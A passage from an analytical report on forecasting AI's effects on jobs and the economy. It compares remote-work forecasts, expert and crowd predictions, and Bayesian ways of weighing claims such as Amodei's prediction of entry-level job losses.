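| Fairlie and Wu | American labor force survey, summer 2026 | No significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish records | Similar early-career falls, but not linked to employers' use of AI |
| Gimbel and colleagues | American occupations | Mix of jobs broadly stable |

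The two American studies of young people measure different things. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop lowers employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. The Danish result, which Karger and colleagues describe, is harder to reconcile with a large effect from AI, because if AI were the cause, the falls should be larger at companies that use it more.

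Studies also disagree about whether AI affects pay or jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that companies adjusted mainly through employment. But *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), which covered 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, found that real wage growth in highly exposed occupations fell by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable change in employment. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, measured exposure by people's actual use of Claude. Because they looked at workers of all ages, they could easily have missed a fall in employment limited to the youngest.

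Few workers say they have lost a job to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 9% credited it with a promotion. Three per cent of the workforce would still be nearly 5 million people. But people don't always know why they lost a job, and the 3% leaves out people whom companies never hired.

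There is fairly good evidence that hiring of young people has weakened in jobs exposed to AI, but the evidence that AI caused this is not as strong. Nothing so far suggests unemployment of the kind Amodei described. In September, *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (Berger, 2026) reported that the American job market was regaining momentum.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

People mostly remember the dramatic predictions that failed, but sceptics have made similar mistakes. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by 2005 or so it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. Smith (2026) points out in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* that the United States was already in a productivity boom driven by information technology when Krugman wrote this.

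Forecasts of AI investment have repeatedly been too low. Furman notes that analysts keep raising their predictions for the data centre buildout. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports that five large technology companies spent about $97 billion on buildings and equipment in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, and that analysts expect them to spend more than $800 billion in 2026. Van Nieuwerburgh, who also helped build the model of office values, projects that American AI investment will average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032.

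An official jobs projection may also have underestimated job losses. Simple AI's *The Contact Center Workforce Just Hit Its 2034 Forecast, Nine Years Early* cites a CMP Research count of 2,595,750 frontline customer-contact workers in the United States in 2025, already below the level the Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected for 2034. However, Simple AI sells software to replace such workers, and the count and the projection may not cover exactly the same jobs.

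| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome so far | Direction | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013: 47% of jobs at high risk | Perhaps a decade or two | A feasibility estimate | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| Hinton, 2016: no need to train radiologists | 2021, or 2026 | Record training posts in 2025 | Wrong | Unresolved | Wrong |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023: global output up 7% | Ten years, no clear start | Small productivity effects | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |
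| Acemoglu, 2024: productivity up 0.7% | 2034 | Small productivity effects | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| Altman: customer support "totally gone" | None | Down 5.3% worldwide, growing in the Philippines | Close | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| Amodei, 2025: half of entry-level office jobs gone | May 2030 | Studies disagree | Close | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| Fink, 2026: highest graduate unemployment in years | Summer 2026 | No significant rise | Wrong | Unresolved | Wrong |
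| Bureau of Labor Statistics: fewer contact-centre workers | 2034 | Perhaps below that level in 2025 | Right | Unresolved | Unresolved |

Only Hinton's and Fink's forecasts have passed their dates, and both predicted too much too soon. We can't infer much about the other forecasts from these two, because forecasts with short deadlines are the first that can fail. A forecast that AI would have little effect until 2035, for example, can't be scored for another nine years.

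### The same questions for economists, AI specialists and forecasters

For a Forecasting Research Institute survey, Karger and colleagues asked the same economic questions of 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, and the questions had detailed resolution criteria.

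Respondents predicted US economic growth twice, first overall and then assuming one of three levels of AI capability in 2030. At the "rapid" level, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

| Group | Growth a year to 2030 | If AI progress is rapid | Growth a year to 2050 | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
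| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

(Each figure is the group's median for the average growth rate over the five years before the date.)

The groups' forecasts for 2030 are almost identical, although public debate might suggest that economists and AI specialists disagree widely. Their forecast of 2.5% is higher than most official forecasts, which tend to be nearer 2%. The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 12.6%.

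Forecasts varied more within each group than between groups. Karger and colleagues found that most of the experts' disagreement about the long run concerned what very capable AI would do to the economy, not how soon it would arrive. If that is right, faster progress in AI would remove the doubt about capability but leave the larger doubt about its effects. Even assuming rapid progress, the economists' typical range for growth in the late 2040s ran from 1% to 7% a year.

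The economists who expected little change cited slow adoption, an ageing population and shortages of power and chips, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. In the rapid scenario, they expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050, and they attributed about half of that, some 10 million jobs, to AI. But they forecast unemployment of about 6% in that scenario, well below Amodei's 10 to 20%.

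The institute hopes to learn in 2030 which group to trust. The main growth forecasts won't help much, because a difference of 0.1 points is smaller than statisticians' revisions to GDP. The sample is also limited, since only about 3% of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted finished the survey, and only two of the economists came from its list of especially well-known ones.

Metaculus runs similar questions continuously. Its forecasters at first expected American employment to fall by about 3% by 2035, whereas the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected growth of about 3%. On 5 December 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was that employment would be at its 2025 level in 2027, then 0.9% below that level in 2030 and 2.2% below it in 2035. For software developers, the median forecast was a fall of 10% by 2035, but the middle half of the forecast ranged from a fall of 32% to a rise of 5%.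 The forecasters also expected that in 2030, 9.5% of new graduates would be unemployed and productivity would be 15% higher than in 2025, a rise of almost 3% a year.

These forecasts will take years to test, but some earlier questions have reached their deadlines. In late 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave a 7% chance that the white-collar share of American workers would fall at least two percentage points below its 2022 level before 2026. It very probably didn't fall that far. With total employment unchanged, such a fall would have meant about 3.2 million fewer white-collar jobs, but Gimbel and colleagues found the mix of occupations broadly stable. If the share didn't fall that far, the crowd's Brier score was 0.07², or about 0.005.

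In Metaculus' *Will the U.S. employment to population ratio fall below 50% before 2027?* (2024), which closes in less than four weeks, 106 forecasters put the chance at 0.2%. They will almost certainly be right, since even the sudden closures of 2020 only lowered the ratio to 51.3%. In an earlier question on the RAND Forecasting Initiative, 60 people gave a 98% chance that employers would ask for AI skills in fewer than 3.2% of American job advertisements in December 2022, and the figure was 2.0%.

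The crowds did well on all three questions, but anyone who predicted no dramatic change would also have done well. Their longer-range forecasts are more informative. On a related question, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1.9% chance that the employment ratio would fall below its 2020 low in 2026, and an 8% chance for 2030.

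## Is remote work a fair comparison for AI?

It is reasonable to judge forecasts of AI's economic effects by how the office forecasts turned out only if AI resembles remote work in the ways that made offices hard to forecast.

### What they have in common

Remote work and AI affect many of the same people. Programmers, accountants and customer service staff can work from home because they work mostly with information on a screen, and AI can do or speed up much of that work for the same reason.

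Forecasts of remote work and AI both started from counts of what was technically possible, which readers could easily mistake for predictions. The benefits of both also depend on firms reorganising. Remote work saved companies little rent until their leases ended, and faster coding brings few extra software releases until design, testing and approval speed up too. A forecaster who looks only at the technology will expect the benefits of either too soon.

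Many of the people making confident claims about remote work and AI had a financial interest in being believed. Upwork profits from remote work and property firms profit from offices, while AI companies need investors to believe that their products will transform the economy. Some researchers have also studied both subjects. Erik Brynjolfsson surveyed home workers in April 2020 and now studies young people in jobs exposed to AI, and Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh has gone from valuing offices to projecting investment in data centres.

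### Where they differ

Video calling barely improved after 2020, so a forecaster could treat the technology as fixed and ask only how people would use it. But AI keeps getting better and cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a set of AI tests has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

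The exact rate at which AI prices fall is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 3.23-fold a year for one mathematics test and 24.5-fold for another. Even the lower rate could quickly make a feasibility estimate out of date. Suppose a person does a task for $8, while AI does it for $10 and needs $5 worth of someone's time to check the result. At $15, the AI isn't worth using. If its price falls 13-fold in a year, the total drops to $5.77, and the company has a reason to switch. Another 13-fold fall the next year saves only 71 cents more, because the checking still costs $5. Cheaper AI can therefore cause a sudden jump in use and then make little further difference, unless it also becomes reliable enough to need less checking.

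Remote work also changed where people did their tasks, whereas AI can do the tasks itself. An accountant who works from home still has a job, and most people who could work from home wanted to. An accountant whose employer automates the work may lose the job, and so has less reason to help the employer do it. Even the direction of AI's effects on jobs is harder to predict, because employment can rise or fall, while home working was so rare in 2019 that it could hardly fall.

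The pandemic forced nearly every office to try remote work at once, while firms adopt AI mainly because they hope to gain from it or fear that competitors will. Competition spreads a change more slowly than a lockdown does, but the change may be harder to reverse. A bank that orders its staff back to the office can still compete with one that doesn't, but if AI halved the cost of processing a loan, a bank that gave it up would struggle to compete.

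But competition doesn't always work quickly. Before 2020, firms could have saved rent by letting staff work at home, yet hardly any did, even after the technology was good enough. AI may differ because its savings are much larger, or easier for a single firm to get without its clients and rivals changing too.

Finally, AI may speed up its own development and adoption. Unlike video-calling software, it can write code, run experiments and help connect itself to a company's old computer systems. If that effect is large, past technologies are a poor guide to how quickly AI will develop and spread. AI still can't shorten an office lease or make a regulator decide sooner, so some of the old delays would remain.

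### Do experts predict too much change?

Upwork's hiring managers expected about twice as much fully remote work as there is, and KPMG's executives expected a full return to the office that didn't happen. Both groups predicted too much change, whereas experts in forecasting tournaments underestimated what AI would be able to do.

In 2022, 169 subject experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate technology, weapons and other matters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the results for the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the AI outcomes that occurred.

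| Outcome | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad question, these probabilities give Brier scores of 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. But the four outcomes all depended on the same few years of improvement in language models, so they are much closer to one surprise than to four independent ones.

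The same people predicted too much progress in climate technology. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. One possible reason is that hydrogen and carbon capture depend on companies financing and building plants, while raising an AI test score takes only a better model. If so, these misses are a better guide to forecasts of AI adoption than the misses on test scores.

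Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a rule of no change or a simple extrapolation of the trend. Superforecasters may have done so badly on AI because they assumed that little would change, which is a good habit on most questions. An earlier contest, which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, had a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the contest's superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and still did so in the second year, when machine learning researchers had improved. Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus were the best calibrated.

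Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would take until about 2054 to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

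Todd had also underestimated progress, despite being more optimistic than most. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He partly blames a failure to think in multiples. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in a year, adding two points a year gives a forecast of 8% two years later, while doubling every year gives 16%.

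Some forecasters expected AI to advance faster than it has. In April 2025, the research group AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman within a few years. In February 2026, two of the group's researchers calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July they had raised the estimate to about 75%. The unsigned website AI Forecast Ledger grades well-known public predictions in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) and reports that four of the five with settled answers failed.

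The Ledger and the tournaments reach opposite conclusions partly because they choose predictions differently. The Ledger selects the most prominent ones, which tend to be extreme. Of its five predictions, the one that succeeded was about the Mathematical Olympiad, while three of the four that failed were about what people would do with AI (stop needing radiologists, use it to write 90% of code, and employ it as a worker). Five predictions are too few to prove anything, but the same difference appears in larger samples.

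### The forecasts that changed in November 2026

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They mean roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. The earliest of their previous forecasts was Daniel Kokotajlo's, which gave a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

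Their main reason was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

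Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that some experts now think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

These are changes in forecasts, not outcomes. New information often improves forecasts, as it did in the tournaments run by Grossmann and colleagues, but Upwork's hiring managers revised their forecast twice and moved further from the truth each time. METR's range for the acceleration was 1.3 to 3 times, and the estimate covers a single company. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident". They deserve credit for publishing the figures that show this confidence didn't last long.

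Other experts expect much slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. Assuming this happens, their median date was 2050. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all their non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost.

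That survey came before METR's estimate, and one of its short-range forecasts already looked too low before the survey closed. The experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and on 8 May METR reported 3.1 hours.

### Capability, adoption and economic effect

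Capability is what AI can do, adoption is how much people use it, and economic effect is what happens to output, jobs and prices as a result. For remote work, capability was the number of jobs that people could do at home, adoption was the share of days they worked at home, and the economic effects were changes in office vacancy and building values. Adoption depended on capability, and the economic effects depended on adoption, but both also depended on many other things.

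A survey about AI in 2025 lets us compare different kinds of forecasts from the same people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores predictions for the end of that year from 421 people, mostly early in their AI careers. Half of them expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030. The table grades their median forecasts by the cut-offs used for the office forecasts, and the last column compares them with a forecast of no change.

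| Measure | At the start | Forecast | Outcome | Size | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Right | 1.00 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | Right | 1.00 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software fixes) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | Right | 0.40 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Close | 0.93 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Wrong | 0.82 |
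| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Wrong | 0.69 |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | Wrong | −61 |

The forecasts of capability were mostly good. Revenue, a rough measure of adoption, grew almost twice as much as these enthusiasts expected. The starting figure was out of date, but even tripling the corrected figure of about $6.4 billion, the fastest annual growth that many of them assumed, would have given only $19.2 billion. A prediction of no change in public concern would have been far more accurate than theirs.

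Two other results suggest adoption has been faster than expected. According to Todd, most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the share was 5.7%. *AI 2027* overestimated how fast measured capability would improve, but it underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year.

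Forecasters did better on economic effects. Todd notes that most of them expected no large changes in GDP or employment by now, and so far there have been none. This question may have been easier, though, because forecasters could get it right by predicting no change, as they could with many of the questions about offices.

The record of remote work forecasts is most informative about adoption, especially how employers' rules, contracts and habits delay or limit the use of something that already works. We can learn almost nothing from it about capability, because the tools for remote work already existed when the forecasts began. Nor does it justify lowering every forecast of adoption, since Barrero and colleagues' forecast of home working was too low, and so were recent forecasts of AI revenue.

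The lesson about economic effects is to look for other causes. Interest rates changed office building prices about as much as remote work did, and immigration hid New York's loss of residents. AI's effect on employment will be just as hard to separate from the effects of recessions, ageing and trade.

### Comparisons with electricity, computers and the internet

Remote work is only one possible comparison for AI. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in spring 2026 most often compared AI's likely impact by 2040 to electricity's, calling it a "technology of the century". The share who thought this outcome most likely had risen from 38% to 53% in nine months.

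Electricity took decades to change how factories worked. The first American power stations opened in 1882, but electric motors did not supply half of factories' mechanical power until around 1919. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor. The biggest gains came when they rebuilt their factories with a small motor on each machine.

The table adds the approximate delays for several earlier changes to late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

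| Earlier change | Delay | Equivalent date for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Home working, from lockdown to most of the shift | Weeks | Already past |
| Office space, until most leases have ended | 10 years | 2032 |
| Home broadband, from almost none to 70% of American adults | 13 years | 2035 |
| Personal computers, from IBM's first to the 1990s productivity boom | 14 years | 2036 |
| Electricity, from power stations to half of factory power | 37 years | 2059 |
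| Computers, from the first commercial machines to the same boom | 44 years | 2066 |

The rows measure different things, so the dates don't work as forecasts, but they do show how much the answer depends on which comparison is used. Even for one technology, counting from the first personal computer instead of the first commercial computer cuts the delay by two thirds. Someone could count AI from the 1950s and argue that its slow phase is already over.

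Price clearly isn't the only thing holding firms back from using AI. Roodman and Bye find that the price of AI has fallen 54 times as fast as electricity's did in the century to 1973. If the speed of adoption followed price, AI would have gone through electricity's 37 years of adoption in about eight months. But three years after ChatGPT appeared, people were using AI for less than 6% of work tasks. Early versions were much less capable, which explains some of the delay.

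Earlier automation scares suggest instead that the predicted job losses may never come. In 1964 a group of academics and activists warned President Johnson that automation would leave the economy needing fewer and fewer workers, but American employers had added more than ten million jobs by 1970. These cases are also a biased sample, because we call a prediction a scare only after it fails. Grouping them as scares hides the occupations that did shrink, such as telephone operators. None of the earlier machines could do as wide a range of office work as AI already can.

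No single comparison seems enough on its own. Electricity and computers are better guides to how long firms take to reorganise, while remote work is a better guide to how today's office employers make decisions. For predicting AI's capabilities, AI's own trend has been a better guide than any of them.

### What would make the comparison stronger or weaker

The most useful evidence would come from repeating the method that worked best for offices. Researchers could ask a few thousand firms what share of tasks they plan to do with AI in a year's time, then compare the answers with what the firms actually do. The comparison with remote work would be stronger if the answers came within about 25% of the actual share, and weaker if firms repeatedly underestimated their own use because the technology improved after they answered.

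The share of work tasks done with AI is worth watching for the same reason. Todd expects it to reach 12% by 2027, about double the share at the end of 2025. If the share levels off while AI continues to improve, habits and rules are probably the main limit, as they were for remote work. If it keeps doubling, the history of remote work will be a poor guide to how far AI adoption can go.

Hiring could also show whether AI is replacing work, which remote work never did, as well as changing how people do it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expects people with at most a year's experience to remain a small share of new hires at the top 15 technology companies. A further fall in that share would suggest replacement if it were larger at firms that use more AI.

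The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is the clearest test of the comparison. If AI can replace the best human researchers by the end of that year, and progress then speeds up as the group expects, employers' experience negotiating office days will be a poor guide to what follows. If AI companies still depend on their human researchers after 2027, that will show only that this forecast was too early, since AI could reach that point a year or two later.

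## How much weight should a confident prediction about AI and the economy get?

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. A student choosing a degree or an official planning a retraining scheme can't wait until 2030 to see whether he was right, so they need to estimate the probability now. How much his prediction should change their estimate depends largely on how often people make such predictions in cases where the predicted change doesn't happen.

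### Fixing the quantity, source and date

Amodei gave a size and a date but no source, and no official series counts entry-level office jobs. The unemployment rate can mislead as a substitute because it can fall when people stop looking for work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put it at 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, quotes an economist who called the report "awesomely strong", but notes that the labor force had shrunk by 1 million people in a year. If those people had kept looking for work without finding any, the rate would have been about 4.6%.

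Unemployment among recent graduates is a closer measure of the claim. Metaculus' *Will the unemployment rate for recent college graduates in the United States* (2025) sets a clear threshold of 20% or more for three months before 2030. But graduates who settle for other work don't count as unemployed, so entry-level office jobs could halve without the rate coming near 20%.

The payroll records behind *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* fit best, because they count young people's jobs by occupation. A version of the claim that someone could check would be:

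*By May 2030, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI will be at most half its May 2025 level, relative to less exposed occupations, in ADP's payroll data.*

This version doesn't require AI to be the cause, since nobody can observe that directly. It could therefore come true partly for other reasons, such as companies moving junior work abroad.

### From capability to lost jobs

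For half of these jobs to disappear because of AI, AI must be able to do the work, employers must use it, and they must then employ far fewer young people. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) give numbers for each stage in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. They work with Anthropic, which has an interest in the subject. The paper describes three scenarios for 2030 but doesn't say how likely any of them is.

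Their model covers "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62.4% of American workers. The share of cognitive work done with AI is the share of all work that AI can affect, multiplied by the share of that work people do with AI, then divided by 62.4%.

| Scenario for 2030 | Work AI can affect | Share of it done with AI | Cognitive work done with AI | Unemployment |
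|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 6% | Up 0.1 points |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 19% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 48% | Nearly 12% |

The last two unemployment rates come from *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026). Only the extreme scenario reaches the 10 to 20% that Amodei suggested. By the same calculation, AI did about 2% of cognitive work in mid-2026, so its share would have to double roughly every nine or ten months to reach 48% by the start of 2030.

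Even then, employment can fall by much less than the share of work automated. In the substantial scenario, AI does about 14% of all cognitive work without a person, which is three quarters of AI's total share, yet cognitive employment falls by only 4%. In the model, rising output and new tasks for people make up much of the difference. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* acknowledges that some economists who reviewed the model doubted whether the exposed occupations would shrink at all.

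We can turn the three stages into a probability by multiplying, as long as each number assumes that the earlier stages have happened. These are invented:

- There is an 80% chance that AI will be able to do most entry-level office work by 2030.
- If it can, there is a 50% chance that most employers will use it that way.
- If they do, there is a 50% chance that employment of young people in those jobs will halve.

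The result is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20%.

The 80% isn't extreme. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 at 61%, and even the moderate scenario included AI completing coding tasks that take a person five days. Some measures of AI's abilities have since risen faster than experts expected.

Chains like this tend to give answers that are too low, because they count only one route to the outcome. For example, employers might stop hiring juniors before AI can do the work, because they expect it to improve. Suppose the chance of halving is 10% if AI is capable but most employers don't use it this way, and 2% if it isn't capable.

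| What happens | Chance | Chance that jobs then halve | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable and most employers use it | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| AI is capable but most employers don't | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| AI isn't capable | 20% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Total | 100% | | 24% |

Raising each of the original three numbers by ten percentage points would lift the answer from 20% to 32%. Splitting an event into enough stages can also make it look very unlikely, since ten stages at 80% each multiply to 11%.

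### What the speaker's word is worth

Another way to reach a probability is to start with an estimate made before hearing the forecaster and then adjust it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is how often the forecaster says "yes" when the event later happens, divided by how often they say "yes" when it doesn't.

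A hypothetical forecaster says "yes" in 80% of the cases where an event happens and 40% of the cases where it doesn't. Because "yes" is twice as common when the event happens, hearing it doubles the odds. A prior probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, therefore rises to odds of 2 to 9, or about 18%.

Counting cases shows why the answer is so low. Out of 1,000 such events, 100 happen, and the forecaster says "yes" to 80 of them. The other 900 don't happen, but the forecaster says "yes" to 360 of them. Only 80 of the 440 "yes" predictions come true. To move a listener from 10% to 50%, the forecaster would need to say "yes" to, for example, 90% of the events that happen and only 10% of those that don't, a ratio of 9.

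The share of chief executives in KPMG's surveys who expected a full return to the office swung widely while home working hardly changed, so their ratio was close to 1. If a group is about as likely to say "yes" whether or not something is going to happen, its answer should not change a 10% estimate.

Amodei's ratio is hard to estimate. He knows more than almost anyone about what the next AI models will do, but he has little record of predicting employment. His original claim was an opinion, with no published model behind it. His emphasis has also shifted, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In May 2026 Amodei argued that when AI automates 90% of a job, people do the remaining 10% and produce far more. A month later he again warned of significant, lasting job losses. He also has a financial interest in people believing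 that AI is powerful, although frightening them about their jobs could bring regulation his company would rather avoid.

Press coverage makes these predictions even weaker evidence, because journalists mostly quote the boldest of the hundreds of executives who have views on AI and jobs. A reader would see headlines about disappearing jobs whether or not the jobs were about to disappear. A second executive who makes the same prediction should not get full weight either. Two forecasters with likelihood ratios of 2 would together raise a prior of 10% to 31%, but only if they had reached their views separately.

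Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, publicly disagrees with Amodei, which makes his view more credible than if it came from a rival company. Lichtenberg reports McCrory's finding that workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude had seen no greater rise in unemployment than other workers. In July 2026 McCrory wrote that he didn't think AI would raise unemployment noticeably over the following year. That forecast runs only to mid-2027, so he and Amodei could both be right.

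McCrory's data are also weaker evidence against Amodei than they look. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, including McCrory, the three scenarios hardly differ until after 2027, so a calm job market in 2026 is nearly as likely in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. If the chance of calm were 80% when large job losses were coming and 95% otherwise, seeing calm would lower a 10% estimate of the probability of large losses only to about 9%.

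### Adjusting the size and the date

The direction of the change Amodei predicts deserves far more confidence than its size. Forecasters got the direction right in most of the office predictions but often missed the size. Hiring of young people in exposed jobs has also already weakened. An 85% chance that their relative employment will be lower in 2030 than in 2025 seems reasonable, though this figure is a judgement and was not calculated.

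A baseline for the size comes from the payroll study, which found a relative fall in employment of 16% between late 2022 and September 2025, or about 6% a year. At that rate, employment would fall 27% over the following five years and would not halve until about 2036, so Amodei could be right about the size but six years early.

A fall of half in five years would be very fast even for a single occupation. A forecaster quoted by Metaculus points out that employment of photographic process workers fell by 50% from 2010 to 2015, and digital cameras had made that job nearly obsolete. Entry-level office work covers many occupations, and some of them will surely hold up better than film processing did. But employers can shrink a young workforce quickly by not replacing people who turn 26 or are promoted.

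Crowds expect much smaller changes, though their questions cover workers of all ages. Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reported that forecasters expected the most vulnerable occupations to shrink by 17.2% by 2035. By 5 December 2026, Metaculus forecasts for the three occupations with the largest expected losses (software developers, financial specialists and sales representatives) averaged a fall of only about 10%. Forecasters had become less worried about these jobs during a year when AI's abilities advanced very quickly.

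One way to use both the trend and the bold claim is to move part of the way from one to the other:

estimate = baseline + weight × (forecast − baseline)

If the prediction gets a weight of a quarter, the expected fall is 27 + 0.25 × (50 − 27), or about 33%. That weight is invented, and a forecaster with a good record on employment would deserve a larger one. A weight of zero would mean ignoring what people who build AI predict.

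### Widening the range

A single figure of 33% suggests more precision than anyone has. Past errors give a rough idea of how wide the range should be. The table multiplies 33% by the ratio of the actual change to the change forecasters predicted.

| Earlier forecast | Predicted change | Actual change | Actual ÷ predicted | Applied to a 33% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's: office vacancy | +4 points | +1 point | 0.25 | 8% |
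| Ozimek: moves because of remote work | 14 million | 4.9 million | 0.35 | 12% |
| Upwork's managers: fully remote workers | +10.6 points | About +8 points | 0.75 | 25% |
| Barrero and colleagues: days at home | +15 points | +21 points | 1.4 | 46% |
| Epoch AI's respondents: AI companies' revenue | +$11.3 billion | +$25.7 billion | 2.3 | 75% |

The range is 8% to 75%, and a 50% fall is well within it. One of the five cases ends above 50%, which would put the chance that Amodei's claim comes true at about 20%. Five cases can't support that number on their own, and a different five would give another answer. But their errors ran in both directions, so it would be wrong to assume that scaling down every forecast is cautious.

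The economists' ranges were also wide. They expected 59.1% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2030 if AI progress was rapid, compared with 62.6% in 2025. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* gives the range around that forecast as 54.7% to 62.3%. At the top of that range, rapid AI progress would have almost no effect on participation.

### Combining several forecasts

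Averaging helped with the six predictions of home working, and it can help here too. For two forecasts, the weighted average is

combined = *w* × first forecast + (1 − *w*) × second forecast

In 1969 the economists John Bates and Clive Granger used forecasts of airline passenger numbers to show that combining two forecasts could produce smaller errors than either forecast alone. The best weights depend on the size of each forecaster's past errors and how closely those errors moved together. But later research has often found that equal weights do about as well as carefully estimated ones, because weights calculated from a short record mostly reflect luck. The record on offices has only two or three independent results, so equal weights are a sensible default here.

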